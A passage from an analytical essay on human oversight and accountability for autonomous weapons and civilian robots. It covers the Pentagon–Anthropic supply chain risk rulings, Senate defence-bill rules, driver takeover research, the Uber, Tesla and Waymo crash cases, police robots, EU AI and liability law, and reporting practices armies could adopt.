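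Each side's position had a weakness. If, as the Pentagon says, its AI doesn't select targets autonomously, Anthropic's restriction would have made little difference to it at the time. The Pentagon could answer that it was protecting its freedom to act later. Anthropic was asking the armed forces to depend on a private company's interpretation of two broad phrases. The two sides had already disagreed about whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

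#### The blacklisting and the two rulings

On 27 February 2026, Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would exclude Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products permanently and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. The Pentagon also formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts.

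| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement law, Section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No, it excluded the company for refusing a contract term |
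| Was the procedure fair? | No | Yes, or any lapses made no difference |
| Result | Designation blocked permanently | Designation upheld by two judges to one |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, called the government's record of its reasons "slim". MeriTalk reported that she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

The decision in Washington depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The law covers the risk that someone will sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought the law was about "what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence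 system using Claude might "fail to engage" when needed.

The fear makes sense for a weapon with 20 seconds to stop a missile. But a refusal a company has announced in advance is easier to plan for than hidden sabotage, because testers can look for it and the Pentagon can keep the model out of that weapon. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought Congress was concerned with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

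Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described the ruling as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but doesn't bar Anthropic from the whole government. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

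Neither court decided whether autonomous weapons are acceptable. Both cases concerned how the government may treat a supplier that won't help to build them.

#### The memorandum's terms for companies

While the cases continued, the June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. National security agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end a company's contracts and subcontracts if it has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each exception to two of the President's advisers within 30 days.

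The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is a little less clear. It plainly covers a company that could switch off a model during a battle, but arguably not one that sells a model with a published list of tasks the model won't perform and has no further involvement with it. Few companies are likely to risk their contracts to test whether such a list is allowed.

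The privacy group EPIC complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and holds commanders responsible for preventing it, but it leaves enforcement to the same agencies that use the AI.

### Who should set the limits

A company knows its product's weaknesses better than its customers do, and it can refuse to sell for a use it considers unsafe. But it is poorly suited to set limits for a whole army, because nobody elected it, it can change its mind when it needs money, and the army can buy from a competitor.

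The executive has the military knowledge and commands the forces. Voters can remove a president, but they can hardly judge targeting rules they never see. "All lawful uses" is also a weak limit where the law is vague and the Pentagon writes the detailed policy. Courts can stop the government from punishing a critic, but they have to wait for a case and tend to defer to the armed forces in wartime. In April, the Washington court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation after weighing financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

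That leaves the legislature as the best body to set the minimum limits. It can debate them in public, apply them to every supplier and make them hard for one official to withdraw. The executive would still write the detailed rules, and companies could still refuse to sell. The weakness of this approach is that it depends on the legislature passing a law.

#### The Senate committee's provisions

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons to its draft of the annual defence bill. The rules largely follow a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Their announcement, *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), linked that bill to the blacklisting of AI companies. The committee's Republican majority accepted the rules.

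*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the draft's main provisions. The draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and explain what that involves. People would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. AI could not decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft would also ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

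The draft is far from a ban on autonomous weapons, since it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. But its requirement to allow intervention could have a large effect. The senators' summary, the *RAIDA One Pager* (2026), says operators must be able to deactivate "any deployed AI-enabled system" manually. Taken literally, that would rule out an AI-guided munition with no radio link. The testing provisions look weaker because they rely on an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

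The House passed a less detailed version of the defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. It tells the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when updating its directive on autonomous weapons, but leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate had failed on 14 July, with 50 in favour and 46 against, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Democrats blocked the debate because of the war with Iran and the level of spending, not because of the rules on AI.

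Committee staff began negotiating a joint version in September anyway. In mid-November, Legal 500 expected no vote before December but thought a bill would probably become law in some form. If the talks fail, the Democrats could start again in the next Congress, when they will control both chambers. The committee's proposal for a robotics command was also in doubt by early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

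### What the public and soldiers think

Supporters of the Senate's rules can point to public opinion and at least one senior member of the administration. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) cites Vice President Vance's call to keep life-and-death decisions in human hands. In a 2026 poll by the same advocacy group, 75% of Americans agreed that people should exercise meaningful judgment over the use of lethal force in war and not leave it "entirely to AI systems". The group gave no details of its method when it cited the figure, and the statement is worded in a way that is hard to disagree with. Someone who wants a person to approve every shot and someone who only wants a general to approve the mission could both agree with it.

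Ipsos surveyed people in 28 countries around the end of 2020 for campaigners against lethal autonomous weapons, and found that 61% opposed the use of these weapons and 21% supported it. But opposition depends on the circumstances. In Michael Horowitz's experiments with American respondents (2016), support rose when people were told that other countries were developing such weapons or that the weapons would protect American troops. Governments can be expected to use the first of these points, which is the argument from speed.

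Soldiers have doubts too. *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2019) found that American troops who direct air strikes from the ground generally preferred aircraft with a pilot on board to remotely piloted drones, especially when their own side was close to the enemy. Paul Lushenko, an Army officer, surveyed officers at American war colleges in 2023 and found that their trust in AI-enabled weapons depended on what the weapons were for and how closely people supervised them. Neither these studies nor the public surveys measured trust in the leaders who would give the orders, so the public surveys can't show how many people who accept their current government having an autonomous weapon would accept the next one having it.

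## Whether the same concerns apply to civilian robots

People also have to trust the companies and officials behind civilian robots. But unlike an autonomous weapon, which may be working as intended when it kills someone, a self-driving car that kills someone has failed. The company that runs the car may lose money and its permit, so it has both selfish and moral reasons to prevent deaths.

The table compares the two kinds of machine, along with surgical robots and the few robots that police have armed.

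| | Autonomous weapon | Self-driving car | Surgical robot | Armed police robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is harm intended? | Yes | No | No, beyond the cuts the patient agreed to | Yes, in rare cases |
| Does an enemy interfere? | Constantly | Rarely | Hardly ever | The suspect may |
| Can victims sue? | Rarely with success | Yes | Yes | Yes, but American officers have some immunity |
| Can it stop safely? | Usually, except in defence against an attack | Often, but not in fast traffic | Usually | Usually |
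| Do outsiders learn of failures? | Rarely | Often, because the law requires reports | Often, for the same reason | Sometimes |

Testing is more useful for civilian robots than for military ones because civilian robots don't face an enemy. Protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, but most road users aren't trying to fool the software. An error rate that engineers measured last month is therefore a better guide to next month than it would be in a war.

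Stopping is often safer for a weapon than for a civilian robot. A drone that breaks off its attack usually leaves everyone near the target alive, while a car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway may cause a crash. Stopping can do harm even at low speed. Waymo's robotaxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock during power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026).

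### Taking back control of a car

Driver-assistance systems steer and control speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. With conditional automation, drivers may do something else, such as watch a film, until the car signals them to take over.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how long drivers take to respond when an automated car asks them to take over. The time is measured from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate use of the wheel or brake. In one collection of 520 cases, the average was 2.72 seconds, but averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most drivers respond fairly quickly and a few take far longer, so a car that allows only the average time puts slower drivers in danger.

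Drivers can also touch the brake before they have regained control of the car. In an experiment described in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.1 seconds to press a button to take over and another 3.9 seconds to regain control of the car. The slowest took 21 seconds to regain control. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers about 210 metres in seven seconds, the average total.

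Some cars give much less warning. Researchers tested two real cars in situations that their lane-keeping systems couldn't handle, and the takeover warnings came only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before the cars left the lane, according to *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*. A driver who waited for that warning would almost certainly react too late.

Longer warnings help, but only up to a point. Liang and colleagues found that drivers may treat a very early request to take over as a false alarm. They suggest the car should predict how long the individual driver will need and add a margin.

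On ordinary roads, danger can keep growing after a driver takes over from a driver-assistance system. Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 recordings of these takeovers in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. In 2,031 of the cases they analysed, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time left before a collision, assuming neither vehicle changed speed, fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. The drivers didn't necessarily make things worse, since braking takes time to work and the system might have done no better. But a safety test that ended when the driver took over would have missed the most dangerous moment in most of these cases.

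The concern about reaction time applies fully to cars that hand control back to the driver at speed. Someone supervising a weapon probably needs more time than a driver, though, because they have to judge whether the target is lawful, while a driver usually only has to brake or steer.

### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed her. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

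| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.2 | The software recognises that a collision is imminent but holds back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds as the software starts to slow the car gently |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

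Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of her movements and so couldn't predict where she was going. The engineers also hadn't allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay because they feared false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second they relied on the safety driver, but the car didn't warn her that the delay had begun. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid interference between radars.

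Vasquez was looking down, and records from her phone showed that it had been streaming a video. She had looked towards the place where she had put the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Uber had made inattention more likely. Five months earlier, it had cut the crew from two people to one, and supervisors rarely looked at recordings from the cameras pointed at its safety drivers. Its cars had also driven that route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare. People who approve targets face the same problem. The concern about over-reliance applies fully to civilian robots, because it depends on how people respond to a machine that is nearly always right, whatever the machine is for.

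The legal consequences were uneven. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney (2019), who reviewed the case because the local prosecutor had a conflict of interest, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

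The term "moral crumple zone" only partly fits this case. Vasquez could have prevented the death by doing her job, so it was fair to blame her. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor supervision and weak risk assessment as contributing factors, but the criminal law dealt only with her part. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, which few families of people killed by a weapon could expect.

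### Benavides against Tesla

A civil jury can divide the blame for a crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

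*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts both sides accepted before trial. McGee had pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's limit of 45 miles an hour on that road. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but gave no warning of them and didn't brake. McGee admitted he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) away if he had looked up.

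In the three months that McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, put the car into park and restarted Autopilot. Tesla had the data but didn't significantly restrict his use of the system. In the owner's manual, Tesla told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways and other limited-access roads, but it let them switch it on elsewhere, including on the road where McGee crashed.

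In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million, according to *Benavides v. Tesla*, a news article on the verdict. McGee had already settled with the victims.

Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict. It argued that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash while its driver was pressing the accelerator, and that such verdicts would lead manufacturers to abandon safety features for fear of being punished when drivers misused them. The first argument is fairly strong, and one of the victims' own experts accepted that McGee might have been just as distracted without Autopilot. The second is weaker, because a manufacturer could also reduce its liability by making the feature safer, for example by locking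 out a driver after three or even ten strikeouts.

Judge Beth Bloom rejected the request in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief supporting it in July (*Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). The victims' side replied that jurors had heard enough to conclude that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

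Whatever the appeals court decides, the case shows why the concern about misplaced blame applies only partly to civilian robots. Prosecutors may still charge only the person at the controls of a car, as in Tempe. But victims of civilian robots can make a company hand over its data and ask a jury to judge its design. The relatives of the people killed on the Iranian airliner in 1988 couldn't do that to the makers of the *Vincennes*'s combat system.

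### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs cars that have no driver to blame for a crash. They provide more than half a million trips a week, and the company's own data from 170 million driverless miles indicate that they are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). In January 2026, one of the cars hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in California, causing minor injuries. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reported Waymo's statement that the car had braked from 17 miles an hour to less than six before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder.

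The company also recalled its cars repeatedly in 2026. A recall of this kind usually means new software.

| Recall | Cars | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| April | 3,791 | Slowed down for floodwater on faster roads, then drove into it |
| June | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones, with 13 known cases |
| November, two on one day | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes; didn't stay stopped for police hand signals |

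A passenger told CBS News that his car had sped up among construction signs with police behind it, and that he had expected to die (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The June repair evidently didn't solve the whole problem, since the November recalls again involved closed freeway lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). While engineers worked on the software, Waymo kept its cars off freeways and out of places likely to flood. These limits were set in advance, like limits on the area and duration of a weapon's search.

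A Waymo car can send a question to a remote human assistant when its software is uncertain what to do, but the car continues to drive itself. In February 2026 the company told a US senator that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars each. By the fan-out formula, one assistant can handle that many if each car can go 42 minutes between questions and each question takes a minute to answer. Assistants can fall behind if many cars send questions at once. During the San Francisco power cuts, cars sent a burst of questions about dead traffic lights, and Waymo said that the backlog had added to the congestion.

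The assistants can also be wrong. In January 2026, according to the NTSB, a car in Austin sent an assistant a query about whether a school bus ahead had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

Waymo's figures suggest that its cars are safer than human drivers, and these faults don't show otherwise. The public knows about the faults mainly because the company has to report them to a regulator, so people have less need to trust those in charge. The concern about trust still partly applies, because those in charge could hide a defect or put cars on the road too early. The fears that leaders will start wars more easily, or use robots because soldiers might refuse to fire, don't apply to taxis.

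### Who counts as the driver in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle who is responsible before a crash happens. Once the government has authorised a car to drive itself, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". Prosecutors can't charge that person over how the car drives itself, for instance if it speeds or runs a red light. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts.

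A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", takes over responsibility for how the car drives. It must keep the car as safe as a careful and competent human driver, and the regulator can fine it or withdraw the authorisation. Companies and managers who hide safety information can face criminal charges. Under an earlier law from 2018, the car's insurer pays the victims first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The government aims to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027.

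If the car asks the user-in-charge to take over, the protection lasts only for a set period. Whether the law is fair to slower drivers will depend on the length of that period. A rule based on the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would make many people legally responsible again before they were ready to drive.

The Act wouldn't have protected Vasquez or McGee, since both had a duty to watch the road. It protects people only after officials have decided that the car doesn't need them to watch the road. Armies could make a similar decision before a weapon enters service, by recording whether its operator can realistically stop a wrongful attack. If the operator can't, they could name the officer who will be accountable for such an attack.

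### Surgical robots

Most surgical robots are under much closer control than any car. A surgeon using the da Vinci, the best-known model, sits at a console and looks into a viewer while the instruments inside the patient copy the surgeon's hand movements on a smaller scale. The surgeon is in the loop for every cut, and the instruments lock if the surgeon looks away from the viewer.

Reaction time is therefore a minor concern. The surgical team can usually pause and, if the robot fails, finish the operation by hand, though a patient who is bleeding heavily can't wait long. Over-reliance is also limited while the robot makes no decisions, but surgical robots are starting to make some. In 2025 a robot from Johns Hopkins University carried out part of a gallbladder removal by itself on organs from dead pigs. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, put surgical robots in the same high-risk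 group as autonomous weapons and think people should make the final decisions in both.

Hospitals and manufacturers must report serious failures of surgical robots to the US Food and Drug Administration. Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues used these reports to count 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions in robotic surgery between 2000 and 2013. The reports don't prove that the robot caused the harm, since some patients would have died anyway. Hospitals also don't report every failure. Still, no public record of this kind exists for autonomous weapons.

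### Police robots

In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and then held out for hours in a college building. The police attached about a pound of explosive to a remotely controlled bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and detonated the explosive, killing him. It was the first time American police had deliberately killed someone with a robot. People made every decision, so the robot remained under human control. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers.

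In November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let the police use robots armed with explosives when lives were at imminent risk and no other option would work. After protests, the board reversed its decision a week later.

The law is stricter for police than for soldiers. In an armed conflict, a soldier may attack an enemy fighter who is asleep. Under international human rights standards, police may intentionally kill only when it is strictly unavoidable in order to protect life, and should arrest people if they can. The ICRC argues that police use of autonomous weapons designed to target people would probably break these rules, which allow force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort.

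A remotely controlled robot is less of a problem, but it weakens one common justification for killing. Officers often say they fired because they feared for their own lives, and an officer steering a robot from another room can't make that claim. The Dallas police could argue that the gunman still threatened other people. But a robot that can carry a bomb can also carry a camera, a telephone or tear gas, so it should usually make killing less necessary.

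The concern about trust in the people in charge applies fully to police robots. They can be used against the people their owners are supposed to protect, and a police chief or mayor could order that without putting any officers in danger. San Francisco's reversal also shows that civilians, unlike the people of an enemy country, can vote against those who make the rules.

### The European Union's rules

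Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires designers to build "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a button or something similar. The article also explicitly requires helping them stay aware of automation bias. This may achieve little by itself, since general warnings barely reduced errors in the experiment with a faulty AI.

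These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them until December 2027 for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and until August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Cars are mostly outside Article 14, because the Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle safety rules.

The Act doesn't apply to AI that is used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If a police force borrowed a military system, the exemption would no longer cover it. But the Act's list of high-risk police uses covers tools such as software that assesses evidence, and it doesn't mention armed robots. Armed police robots, the civilian machines most like weapons, may therefore not be subject to the Act's human oversight requirement.

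The EU's new rules on product liability may matter more to victims. They cover products that go on sale from 9 December 2026 and treat software as a product. Victims have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects caused by their updates or by their failure to supply a necessary one.

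### What armed forces could adopt

Crash reporting would be the easiest civilian practice to copy. Since 2021 American regulators have required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. An army could report every wrongful attack and near miss to an outside body, which could publish the totals after a delay so that the enemy couldn't use them. The army would also have to report how often it used each weapon, because five mistakes in 50 attacks are much worse than five in 5,000.

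Investigators could also be independent of the people they investigate. The NTSB doesn't assign legal blame, and victims can't use its reports as evidence when they sue for damages, so witnesses have less reason to hide mistakes. Armed forces already hold separate safety investigations when their own aircraft crash. They could do the same when a weapon kills civilians, as long as a criminal inquiry could still go ahead. The Tempe investigation helped lead Uber to put a second person back in its test cars and install cameras that alert drivers who look away for several seconds. An army could monitor people who approve targets in much the same way.

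Insurance is harder to adopt because private insurers usually exclude war and governments pay for their own losses. But a government could create the same effect as a rising premium by taking compensation out of the budget of the service that made the attack. The service would then have a reason to deny that it had killed anyone, so someone outside it would have to count the deaths.

Crootof's war torts are based on strict liability, which makes someone pay without proof of fault. The EU's rule on withheld evidence would strengthen that proposal. If an army couldn't or wouldn't produce a weapon's records, a court or claims commission could presume that the weapon had malfunctioned. The families would still have to show that the army had carried out the attack, but the army would no longer benefit if records it was supposed to keep were missing.
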